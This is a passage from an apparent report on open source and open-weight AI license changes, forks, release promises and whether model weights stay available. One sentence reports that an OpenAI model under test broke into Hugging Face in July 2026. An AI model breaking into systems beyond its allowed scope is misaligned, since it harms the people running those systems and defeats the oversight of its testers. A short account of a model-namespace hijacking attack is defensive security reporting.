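A group called OpenTF then published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to return Terraform to an open license and keep it there forever, and said it would otherwise fork the last MPL version. By August 23, Edge reports, nearly 100 companies and 365 individuals had signed. HashiCorp did not change the license back, and OpenTF forked Terraform two days later. Edge doubted that HashiCorp could have made a convincing promise to keep the license open even if it had wanted to, because a new owner could break it. HashiCorp's shareholders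 approved a sale to IBM the following year.

The one promise about the future in HashiCorp's Business Source License (BSL) is that each version becomes available under MPL 2.0 four years after publication. The first BSL code, from August 2023, should therefore open in August 2027. This commitment is firmer than a blog post because it is a term of the license itself. Its value is limited, though, since few companies want to run four-year-old code on their servers.

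**Redis** is a database that keeps data in a computer's memory so that applications can fetch it quickly. Of the three companies, Redis had given the plainest assurance. In 2018 it put some add-on modules under terms that restricted selling them, and users worried that the database itself would be next. Redis (2018) answered that the license of the core "is BSD and will always remain BSD". The promise covered only the core, had no conditions or time limit, and lasted five years and seven months.

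Redis (2024) said that most of its commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers, and that these providers were turning its investment into a commodity. Starting with version 7.4, a provider would need a separate agreement with the company. Eight days later, the Linux Foundation (2024) announced Valkey, which continued from Redis 7.2.4 under the BSD license with support from AWS, Google Cloud, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap. One of Valkey's creators, Madelyn Olson of AWS, had worked on Redis for six years.

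Redis added the AGPL as a license option with version 8, which its chief executive announced in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025). Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created Redis and writes as antirez, had argued for this inside the company because the software community had never accepted the SSPL as an open license. The AGPL does not stop Redis from changing the terms again. If Redis holds contributor license agreements from its newer contributors, it can license their code as it likes, as HashiCorp did.

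### Who wrote the code before and after

Dawn Foster works with CHAOSS, a project that develops measures of the health of open source communities. She studied all three pairs of original and fork using the record of commits, or saved code changes, in each project's main repository. She identified contributors' employers from their GitHub profiles and email addresses and, where those failed, from LinkedIn and conversations with people in the projects. The manual work was slow, so she concentrated on people with at least ten commits in a period for Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, and at least five for the other projects.

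| Project and period | Owner's employees | Their share of commits | Outsiders | Their share of commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch, year before | 67 | 92% | 3 | 1% |
| Elasticsearch, year after | 65 | 91% | 2 | 1% |
| Terraform, year before | 21 | 82% | 2 | 1% |
| Terraform, year after | 24 | 91% | 2 | 1% |
| Redis, year before | 6 | 28% | 12 | 54% |
| Redis, six months after | 7 | 74% | 0 | 0% |

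The rest of the commits came from people below the threshold. Elastic and HashiCorp had hardly any regular outside contributors to lose. For Terraform, the share of commits from occasional contributors fell from about 17% to 8%. The license change may have discouraged some of them, but the figures do not show how many of them worked for HashiCorp.

Redis lost every regular outside contributor within six months. The outsiders had made over half the commits but only 12% of the added lines, while Redis employees had added 80%. Foster explains that a few very large changes inflated the employees' total, and she counted both commits and added lines because either can mislead by itself.

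The forks began with very different groups of contributors. Valkey had 29 regular contributors from 10 organizations in its first six months, and 18 of those contributors had worked on Redis. OpenTofu had 31 regular contributors from 11 organizations in its first year, and none of those contributors had worked on Terraform. Employees of one company, Spacelift, added 55% of OpenTofu's new lines that year. Seven Amazon employees added 80% of OpenSearch's new lines in its first year. In the year to September 2024, 40 regular Amazon contributors added 63%.

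Foster concluded that the forks had more varied contributors than the originals, especially the two forks that began under the Linux Foundation. However, the study covers only three pairs and doesn't count users or non-coding work, such as planning and support. It also cannot show whether the forks will last.

### Whether the new licenses made more money

Investors often push for these changes in the hope of higher revenue. RedMonk's *Software licensing changes and their impact on financial outcomes* (2024) examined whether revenue rises after a change, comparing companies' revenue, net income and market value over time. The analysis was limited to companies that had changed a license and also published their accounts, which left MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent.

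Revenue rose after each change, but no faster than it had before. That comparison excludes Confluent, because it changed its license before it went public and RedMonk had no earlier figures. MongoDB's market value grew enormously, Elastic's grew moderately, and HashiCorp's fell. None of the four companies was profitable at the time.

RedMonk's analysis does not support the idea that a stricter license speeds up growth. It also does not show that the change was pointless, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. If cloud providers were about to take a large part of Elastic's business, steady growth was a good result. RedMonk warns that the sample was small and that many other factors influenced these companies, three of which were its clients.

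Managers relicense software because they expect to lose income by keeping it open, so a company may break its promise even if relicensing never increases its revenue.

### Whether the threat of a fork holds an owner back

People who rely on open source often see forking as their protection, since users and developers can take the code elsewhere if the owner misbehaves. Edge calls it a "big hammer". It has worked completely at least once. In 2004 the creator of XFree86, which handled the graphical display on many Linux machines, moved to a license incompatible with the GPL. Foster recounts that the companies and developers who depended on the project endorsed a fork, X.org, and that XFree86 was eventually abandoned.

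The threat of a fork did not stop Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis from changing their licenses. Banon wrote in 2024 that Elastic had changed its license "knowing it would result in a fork". HashiCorp received the threat in writing, with signatures. Redis changed its license after Elastic's and HashiCorp's software had been forked.

Elastic and Redis even counted the forks as part of their success. Banon said the change was painful but had worked, because Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork and customers were less confused about whose product they were using. Trollope said Redis had achieved its goal, since AWS and Google now maintained their own fork. Executives have an obvious interest in describing an expensive dispute this way, but the reasoning makes sense. A fork hurts an owner only if it takes away people the owner wanted to keep, and the owner may be glad if it mostly takes away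 a rival who was selling the owner's software.

Redis lost people it wanted to keep. Trollope admitted that the change had hurt the company's relationship with its community, and by the time Redis returned to an open license, Valkey had more than 700 contributors, according to OpenUK's *Redis reverts to open source* (2025). Redis took about 13 months to return to an open license, while Elastic, which had lost almost no contributors, took three and a half years. This fits the view that a strong fork puts pressure on the owner. But an open license had also become less risky for both companies once their largest rivals were working on forks, and neither company returned to a permissive license. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart.

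Owners also have reason to doubt that anyone will fork their project. Foster counted about 18 projects that vendors had moved from open to non-open licenses since 2018. She found only five forks that had lasted, and all five came from the license changes at Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis.

A fork needs people who will keep paying for the work. RedMonk's *The Post-Valkey World* argues that OpenSearch had done little to reduce Elasticsearch's popularity by 2024 because no other major cloud provider had joined AWS in backing it, while Valkey had several large backers from the start. OpenTofu's experience suggests that funding matters more than familiarity with the code. Its developers had never contributed to Terraform, but companies such as Spacelift and Scalr had built their businesses around Terraform and could not easily abandon it.

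The best sign that forks now deter other owners from relicensing also comes from RedMonk. It reported that interest in Valkey had helped reverse a seemingly settled decision, at a company it did not name, on a question close to licensing. It also reported that its conversations about licensing had changed noticeably within five months. This evidence is thin, but firmer evidence would be hard to get because a company that quietly drops a plan to relicense has no reason to announce it.

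### How users stayed patched

Users who stayed on the old version kept all their rights, but they still needed someone to fix its bugs. A security fix is new code, so the owner can release it under the new license even when it repairs an old version.

Elastic applied its license change to "all maintained branches" of Elasticsearch and Kibana and stopped producing an Apache 2.0 distribution. On its face, this meant that anyone who wanted later fixes from Elastic had to accept the new terms. Most users could do so without losing anything, but the fixes were no use under those terms to a company that sold Elasticsearch as a hosted service. The alternative, OpenSearch, did not exist until ten weeks after the change.

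Mitchell (2023) reports in *HashiCorp's New Licensing* that HashiCorp would keep adapting security fixes to the old MPL versions until the end of the year, a period of less than five months, which he called a responsible gesture. A user named chell0veck asked on HashiCorp's forum which versions of Terraform were still under the MPL, and was told that those releases would keep the license indefinitely but that no new ones would get it. After December 2023, a company on an MPL version could accept the BSL, switch to OpenTofu, or write its own fixes.

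HashiCorp also said that vendors with competing services could no longer use its new bug fixes or security patches. So if someone finds a flaw in code that Terraform and OpenTofu share, HashiCorp can fix it in Terraform, but the OpenTofu developers have to write their own fix.

Redis offered more, promising critical security patches for the BSD versions until it released version 9.0. Any later patches would come under the new licenses. Users could not plan around a date because Redis decides when 9.0 comes out. A company that used Redis only internally could upgrade to 7.4 under the new terms. A cloud provider had to sign an agreement with Redis or move to Valkey. Moving was easiest at the start, when Valkey was nearly identical to Redis 7.2.4, and it gets harder as the two projects add different features.

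## How model licenses change from one version to the next

AI companies can usually change their licenses more easily than software companies can. A company that trains its own model has no outside contributors, so it doesn't need anyone's permission to release the next version under new terms. Since 2025, some developers have loosened their terms and others have tightened them. As with the license changes at Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis, the new terms applied only to new versions, and people who already had an older model kept their old license.

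### DeepSeek and Google loosen their terms

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under its own license, which banned military use, among other things, and required anyone who redistributed the model to impose the same bans. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, under the MIT license, which dropped the bans and let people use R1's answers to train other models. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that DeepSeek's switch led many Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 in 2025.

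Google released its first Gemma models in February 2024 under its own license, which listed prohibited uses and let Google restrict any use it reasonably believed broke the terms. The programmer Simon Willison called the license "slightly janky" when Google used it for another model in September 2025 (Willison (2026), in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*). In 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which is irrevocable by its own terms and has no list of prohibited uses. Companies still using Gemma 3 remain bound by the earlier terms.

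### Moonshot and Z.ai add clauses for hosts

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, moved in the other direction. So did Z.ai, which had released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license in June 2026. Both developers' new clauses cover businesses that host a model on their own machines and sell access to it, termed "Model as a Service" in the licenses. The table also includes a license from the French developer Mistral.

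| Model and release date | Who the clause covers | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the name "Kimi K2" |
| Devstral 2, December 2025 | Companies with over $20 million in monthly revenue | Stay out, since the license gives them no rights |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hosting businesses with over $20 million in revenue across 12 months | Sign an agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use |
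| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hosting businesses with over $10 billion in revenue across 12 months | Pass Z.ai's security review before any commercial use |

Suppose a cloud company earns $50 million a year, including $1 million from hosting Kimi models. Under K2's license, it owed Moonshot nothing, not even a label. To host K3, it needs a contract with Moonshot because the new clause counts the revenue of the whole company and its affiliates. It can keep hosting K2 under the old terms.

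Moonshot's motive was probably much like Elastic's. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, writes that developers use these clauses to get a share of what hosts earn from their models. The clause did not keep hosts away from K3. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers offering the model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Most charged the same price as Moonshot. Lower prices from other hosts are one of the things users hope for from open weights. If the hosts that matched Moonshot's price were sharing revenue with it, that would help explain why they weren't undercutting it.

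Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as "Pure Open", with no regional limits, according to SemiAnalysis. Z.ai made no promise about the next model, so it broke none when it changed the license two months later. Redis, by contrast, had said that its license would always stay the same.

noze's *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by an Italian IT company, found that the new license follows MIT almost word for word apart from the review clause. The definition of a hosting business leaves out companies that build the model into particular features of a product for end users. It also leaves out those that merely relay requests to models hosted by others. A company selling note-drafting software to clinics would therefore not need a review at any size, as long as that was all it did with the model. It could still feel the effects if it rents the model from a large cloud provider that has not passed.

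Z.ai explained the clause more narrowly than it is written. Li Zixuan of Z.ai said that a company with over $10 billion in annual revenue needs the review only if it plans to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). As written, the clause applies to any company of that size with a hosting business, and it requires the review before "any commercial purpose". A cloud provider that wanted GLM-5.3 only to help its own staff write code would seem to need the review too.

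Brand and Lambert also point out that the English text does not define "affiliates", while the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines. The clause sets no deadline for the review. It does require Z.ai to determine the scope and method "reasonably", which would give a company a basis for objecting if Z.ai stalled or asked for too much.

The clause leaves a safety gap because only the largest cloud companies need a review, and they probably have the best security teams. A small host with no security staff can offer the model to anyone without one. The largest companies may serve a great many users, so a few reviews could cover a large part of the model's use, but they would not cover an attacker who downloads the weights and runs the model without a host.

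Unlike the main model, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash has a plain MIT license with no review clause. Z.ai released Flash on August 27, a day before it announced the main model's weights, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). The similar names and dates make the two models easy to confuse, and Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, advises companies that keep a license inventory to list them separately.

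NVIDIA's catalog adds to the confusion. On its *GLM-5.3 Flash* page, NVIDIA says that its own model agreement governs downloads from the catalog, and lists the MIT license under "additional information". The MIT license allows NVIDIA to add terms to the copies it distributes. A user who doesn't want to accept those terms can download Flash from Hugging Face.

### Meta, from Llama to Muse

Meta has changed direction more often than the others. It released its first Llama model in February 2023 for non-commercial research only. Llama 2, released that July, allowed commercial use, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users had to ask for a separate license. The license also prohibited using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Meta lifted that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, on condition that any model trained on its outputs had a name beginning with "Llama". Two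 months later, Meta withheld the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from companies based in the European Union.

When Meta released Llama 3.1, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter in favor of open models. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes two of his arguments. The first was that AI would stay so competitive that opening any given model would not give away "a massive advantage" over the next best ones. The second was that open models are safer, because institutions with a lot of computing power can check bad actors who have less.

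The letter also said that Meta expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry, starting the next year. This was a forecast, so companies that relied on it had no promise to hold Meta to. Zuckerberg had already said that Meta would stop releasing its models openly if their capabilities changed qualitatively and open release no longer seemed responsible.

In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source", according to *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed when it came out in April 2026. Llama users kept the models they had, but Meta released no new open model for more than a year. By August 2026 Llama seemed to be heading for retirement, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word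 vision*.

Meta returned to open weights on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. It chose Apache 2.0, which is looser than any Llama license. On October 15 it released the much larger Muse Spark Open under the new Muse Model License, which is stricter than Apache 2.0 in several ways:

- Products built on the model must show a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label.
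- Large companies that sell the model as a hosted service need a separate agreement with Meta.
- Users must accept a policy that rules out military and critical infrastructure uses.
- The terms also cover derivative models and the model's outputs, so Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether people can safely use those outputs to train other models.

Sources disagree on the revenue threshold above which hosts need an agreement. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, gives it as $20 million over 12 months, while Lambert gives it as $20 million a month. A host that earns $100 million a year would need an agreement under the first figure but not the second, so it should check the license text.

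Lambert expects that many companies will ignore the license and that Meta will pursue only the worst violations. He says almost nobody complied with similar labeling rules for Llama and Kimi. This is unlikely to reassure a cautious company, because Meta could start enforcing the terms at any time.

A few days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for Meta, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion that it could be dangerous if competitors keep their most powerful models secret.

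### Promises to release weights later

Developers often launch a model as a paid service and say they will release the weights later. This is common enough that Mozilla gave such models their own label, "Weights promised, not shipped", in its September 2026 chart of the leading models. Developers can still change their minds until they make the weights public.

| Model | What the developer said | What happened |
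|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 (xAI) | February 2025: after Grok 3 is stable, probably within a few months | Released August 2025 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | August 2025: in about six months | February 2026 passed without a release |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026: weights to follow the launch | Released July 27, 11 days after the launch |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | August 10, 2026: a version of it "in coming weeks" | Released October 15 as Muse Spark Open |
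| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | August 14, 2026: two weeks after launch | Announced August 28 |

Z.ai released GLM-5.2's weights at launch but delayed GLM-5.3's. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai said it needed two weeks to test and strengthen the new model's safeguards because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop attacks on real software flaws, up from 24.4% for GLM-5.2.

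Z.ai then met its release date, and noze puts the upload at August 25, three days early. But a fixed release date is hard to combine with a safety review, because a review can protect people only if a bad result would stop or delay the release. Cornelißen says outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved. If the security partners testing the model had found something serious on the thirteenth day, Z.ai would have had to choose between keeping its promise to users and protecting everyone else. Z.ai could have avoided this conflict by promising to publish the weights within a set time after the model passed named tests.

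In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of its first open-weight language models in more than five years so it could run more safety tests. It gave no new date, so users could not plan for the release, but OpenAI was free to act on what the tests found. It released the models on August 5 under Apache 2.0.

Meta took longer to release the weights for Muse Spark 1.2 than users had reason to expect. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the weights would come "in coming weeks", and Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported "in the next few weeks". The release took more than nine weeks. Meta used at least part of that time for extra safety training, since people would run the model without the guardrails around Meta's own services. Because Meta never gave a date, it can say that it kept its word. Lambert notes that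 Meta had already launched Muse Spark 1.3 by the time it released the weights.

Grok is the clearest case of a developer delaying a promised open release and then missing the next one. Elon Musk's xAI released Grok-1 in March 2024 under Apache 2.0. In February 2025, Musk said that xAI generally opened each version once its successor was fully out. Grok 2 followed six months later, under a license that bars people from using the model or its outputs to train other general-purpose models. Musk then said that Grok 3 would be open in about six months, but xAI did not meet that date.

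None of these promises to release weights specified the license. Musk said that xAI would open source Grok 2, but its license was much more restrictive than Grok-1's. Z.ai had not announced GLM-5.3's license when it promised the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and users who expected another MIT license got the review clause instead. Meta promised the larger model's weights on the same day that it put Glimmer under Apache 2.0, then chose stricter terms for the larger model. A company planning a product around promised weights needs to know the license terms as well as the release date.

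A promise to open a model should cost the developer less to keep as the model ages, since opening a model it has already replaced gives up less income. This may be why Meta was willing to open Muse Spark 1.2 once it had Muse Wonder. But Grok 3 was also an old model by 2026, and its weights had still not been released. The promises that developers kept on time were due within about two weeks, when customers were still paying attention and the same people were probably still in charge. Five cases are too few to establish a general rule.

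### Why a fork of a model is a weaker threat

The developers who forked Redis had everything they needed, because programmers work directly on source code. They could read it, find the part that needed changing, and rewrite it.

People who copy a model's weights can fine-tune them, but to build the next generation they would also need the training data and recipe, which developers seldom release, and a great deal of computing power. This is true even of Glimmer, despite its permissive license. Meta trained it on data generated by its closed Muse Spark models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Anyone repeating that training would need either the data or access to Muse Spark and Meta's permission to train on its outputs.

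GLM-5.3 is the best counterexample to this argument. According to Z.ai's model card, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every gain came from post-training, in which a developer takes a model that has already learned from a huge body of text and trains it further on particular tasks. GLM-5.2 was already public under the MIT license, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could legally have used its weights to try to make similar improvements without paying for a new base model.

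Doing so would still have been hard. Z.ai trained the model in many simulated workspaces on long tasks, such as finding out why a training system had slowed down and fixing it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai needed more workspaces than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build them. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable and then scored the model's work. Z.ai has not released the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so an outsider would have had to create most of this from scratch.

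The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 also suggests that outsiders mostly make large models easier to run and seldom try to improve them. It listed 37 compressed versions and only 3 fine-tuned ones. Those counts leave out work that people keep private or don't label, and a model of 753 billion parameters is expensive to fine-tune.

A copy that is not updated also loses value quickly. Z.ai's new version gained seven points in about two months on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of useful work. A group that had forked GLM-5.2 in protest at the new license would have been well behind almost at once. This makes R smaller in the inequality K > qD + R, because a developer loses few users to a fork that cannot keep up.

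Some users don't need a fork to match the developer's newer models. A company whose product already drafts clinic notes well enough with GLM-5.2 mainly needs someone to correct the model's faults. Outsiders could do much of that by fine-tuning, but it is hard to find someone to pay them. Cloud providers backed Valkey, a fork of Redis, because their customers' applications depended on Redis. They have less reason to fund a fork of a model, because if they dislike its new license they can offer a different model.

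### Whether rival models do the same job

Perhaps nobody needs to fork a model if another developer offers an equally good open one. A developer that tightens its license too far would then lose users to that competitor, and R would be large after all.

Willison argued in April 2025 that Llama's license had become a liability because Gemma, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen were real alternatives. In August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most traffic on OpenRouter had open weights, according to Mozilla, and GLM-5.3 tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index. A user who disliked Moonshot's terms could therefore find a model of about the same quality whose terms affected only the very largest hosts.

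Despite competition, the leading developers Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta all tightened their license terms between July and October 2026. The clauses in the K3 and GLM-5.3 licenses share much of their wording. Brand and Lambert add that the license for MiniMax's M3 requires agreements above a revenue threshold and bans some uses, and that Alibaba released its largest Qwen model under a custom license. A host leaving one of these developers over its license would have found similar clauses at several of the others.

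Competition seems to loosen licenses more for smaller models. Z.ai put Flash under the MIT license, Meta put Glimmer under Apache 2.0, and Mistral did the same with the smaller version of Devstral 2. Many users can run small models themselves, so hosts probably pay less for the right to sell them, and developers give up less revenue by licensing them permissively. European law may also be a factor. Kitson notes that the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risks. The most capable models are the most likely to fall outside the exemption, so their developers have less to gain from a permissive license.

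Lambert also observes that Western models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and quality. Muse Spark Open was the strongest American open model by a wide margin when it came out, so users who insisted on an American model had no comparable alternative, and Meta was freer to impose a stricter license. Lambert thinks that licenses have not decided which models people adopt so far, though he expects that this could change. If he is right, developers have had little reason to fear losing users over their license terms.

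To switch to even a good substitute, the clinic company would have to repeat its fine-tuning and adjust the software around the new model. Because the new model would have its own faults, the company would also have to repeat its tests for dangerous dosing advice before any clinic could use it.

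## Whether the weights stay available to download

A license is useful only to people who have the files. Suppose the clinic company kept its fine-tuned model but not the original checkpoint, and two years later it wants the original back to repeat the fine-tuning with better notes. Its license still permits that, but the company has to find a copy and confirm that it is the unaltered checkpoint the developer published.

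When a developer deletes its page on a model hub, the license and other people's copies remain. But users lose the official source, which was their evidence of what they were downloading, and they often lose the accompanying documents.

### Three models that developers withdrew

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 and deleted it within hours. In a post reproduced by Android Authority, the team apologized for having "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks how readily a model produces insults, threats and other abusive text. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) reports that Microsoft's Deployment Safety Board had to approve every model before publication, and that the researchers' announcement also disappeared. By then, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub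 and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

Hardly anyone had built on WizardLM-2 yet, so its removal disrupted little. The hosting company OctoAI kept offering the model under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned" and had the testing firm Vijil run a toxicity test on it. WizardLM-2 passed 98.33% of the test, compared with 89.46% for its base model. Outsiders can evidently do some of a developer's safety work after the developer withdraws a model. But OctoAI was selling access to the model, so it had an interest in a good result. Only 50 of the 9,900 prompts were adversarial attacks, and a test for abusive language reveals little about other dangers.

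Runway's removal of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024 caused far more trouble, because people had been building on the model for nearly two years. Runway's reasons are unclear. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) raised the possibility that the reason was child sexual abuse imagery, which the model had been implicated in producing and may have been trained on. Hugging Face had also flagged the rights to the model as potentially disputed between Runway and Stability AI after an earlier takedown request, in *Legal issue(s)*, a discussion on the model's page.

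Copies of *Stable Diffusion v1.5* survived under other names, including an archival re-upload by ZXC172, but some software still failed. Diffusers, a widely used library for running image generators, looked up the model's settings in Runway's repository when it loaded certain files. The settings were a few small text files, but users who had not saved them locally could not load the weights they had until they pointed the library to a different repository.

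Almost a year later, in July 2025, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked Hugging Face to reset a license status because the page for accepting the license had disappeared along with the model. Another user replied with the address of a copy of the model.

On August 25, 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices. Within two weeks it withdrew the code but left some of the weights available. Microsoft wrote on the project's GitHub page, *VibeVoice* (2025), that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe those uses, though the page lists impersonation and fraud among the risks.

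Microsoft first said that it was disabling the repository "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible", which suggested that the code might return. That wording survives in someone else's copy of the page. In the current notice, Microsoft says only that it removed the code. In July 2026, Microsoft still listed the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter version in its official Hugging Face collection.

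Volunteers backed up the project almost at once. The log of one community fork, *VibeVoice* (2025), records a backup on September 4, a day before Microsoft restored its repository without the code. The fork now supports fine-tuning the model to new voices, which could help impersonators as well as podcasters. People who rely on the fork need volunteers to keep maintaining it.

Copying also defeats removals that most people would support. In 2025 the sharing site Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, banned models that recreate the likeness of real people. 404 Media found that users organized to archive the models and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

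### How to tell whether a copy is genuine

A mirror is a copy hosted by someone other than the developer. Microsoft published the image generator Mage-Flow in the summer of 2026 and soon removed it from Hugging Face. In an unusually careful unofficial mirror, *Mage-Flow*, the user M-vdBerg re-uploaded the files under the original MIT license, kept Microsoft's model card word for word, and warned that re-hosting added no safety review or support.

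M-vdBerg also published checksums. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code. M-vdBerg computed these checksums from an archived copy, so if the clinic company gets the same code from its download, that shows only that the download matches the archived copy. The entry for Microsoft's revision number, which could have linked the mirror to the original, contains only a placeholder. There is no evidence that the files are bad, but an outsider has no independent way to check.

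A mismatch doesn't prove tampering either. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* offers the same model repackaged for another program, including a compressed version, so even untampered files wouldn't match Microsoft's originals.

A digital signature would solve more of the problem than a checksum alone. The developer signs the checksum with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Users could then confirm where a checkpoint came from even if they downloaded it from a mirror years after the developer closed its page. They would need to get the public key from a source they trust, and the signature would not show whether the model is safe.

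Without such a check, a familiar model name can mislead users. Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name followed by the model's name, and when an owner deletes the account, someone else can register it. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found models in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogs whose owners had deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned account names, uploaded a model containing hidden code, and deployed it through Google's catalog, which gave them access to the machine running it. The same attack worked through Microsoft's catalog. Google now scans for such models daily.

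Renaming an account can also expose users to attack. Hugging Face redirects requests from a model's old address to its new one, but the redirect fails if a stranger registers the old name. If a company buys a developer and deletes the developer's account, it could leave every product that uses the old address vulnerable.

Even the official page can change without notice. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models and found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the version name nor the documentation. Files could also change through an attack. In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). An intruder with enough access could replace both a file and the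 checksum beside it, so developers would do well to publish checksums elsewhere too. A careful user keeps a copy and records the checksum on the day of the download.

A mirror's documentation warrants as much caution as its files. One VibeVoice re-upload, copied from another user's re-upload, still has a model card in which the Microsoft team says it will update "this repository" if it learns of problems. Microsoft does not control that repository, and a fix it published elsewhere would not reach the mirror automatically.

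Some developers also gate their official page. vaidyas (2026), in *Unlocking Hugging Face Gated Models in Microsoft Foundry*, describes gated models as behind "an explicit access boundary defined by the model owner". Users typically have to sign in and accept terms, and sometimes wait for approval. Gating can give the developer a list of people to warn about a fault. It also lets the developer stop new downloads without deleting anything, so a promise to keep a model "available" should specify who will have access.

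### What it costs to keep a very large model online

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files took up 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face when the weights came out (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). This table uses assumed prices of $20 a month to store a terabyte and $50 to send a terabyte to a user.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for one year | 1.56 × $20 × 12 | $374 |
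| Storage for five years | $374.40 × 5 | $1,872 |
| One full download | 1.56 × $50 | $78 |
| 10,000 full downloads | $78 × 10,000 | $780,000 |

A university department or a determined hobbyist could afford to store K3. Offering it for public download is expensive, and the cost rises with the number of downloads. A budget of $20,000 over five years would cover the storage and about 230 full downloads.

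Keeping a copy is also much easier than using one. The download takes about three and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. Using the model requires holding the weights in memory, which would take at least 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

The developer usually doesn't pay to keep released weights available. Hugging Face generally stores public models for free and earns money from other services, such as running models for customers. People who download a model supply their own computing (Fortune, 2026). So a developer that promises to keep weights on Hugging Face is mostly promising not to delete them, and it relies on Hugging Face to keep paying for storage.

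In August 2026, Nvidia announced a deal to buy the model hub Hugging Face. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) reports that the hub held more than 3 million models and quotes an analyst who thought it "likely needs deeper pockets to scale". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the hub would remain open to the whole AI ecosystem. Nvidia has a good reason to keep that promise, because people who download models usually run them on its chips, but that reason is weaker for an old checkpoint that almost nobody runs. Hugging Face can also remove models under its own content policy, which it applies unevenly, according to Stokel-Walker's *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

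Commercial hosts are only a partial backup. The providers that offered K3 on its first day presumably each had a copy of the weights, but they sell the model's output and have no duty to share them.

### How often models disappear

Good measurements are scarce. Ajibode and colleagues found that 95 of their 52,227 repositories, or about 0.18%, became inaccessible during their study. But this figure counts every repository equally. All 52,227 models derived from 299 base models, so the loss of one base model could affect hundreds of others, as Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed. The study also couldn't count models that had disappeared before it began.

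*What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the thousand most popular models dropped out of the top thousand from one snapshot to the next. Most of those models were probably still online, but falling popularity does raise the risk that a model will be lost, because fewer people make new copies.

Developers could make a model harder to delete by registering a DOI for it, a permanent identifier like those journals give to articles. On Hugging Face, the owner of a model with a DOI has to ask the hub's staff before deleting it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, found that only a small subset had a DOI. Those models got 29 times as many downloads as the rest, perhaps because the developers who register DOIs are careful ones with popular models.

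### What a government can switch off

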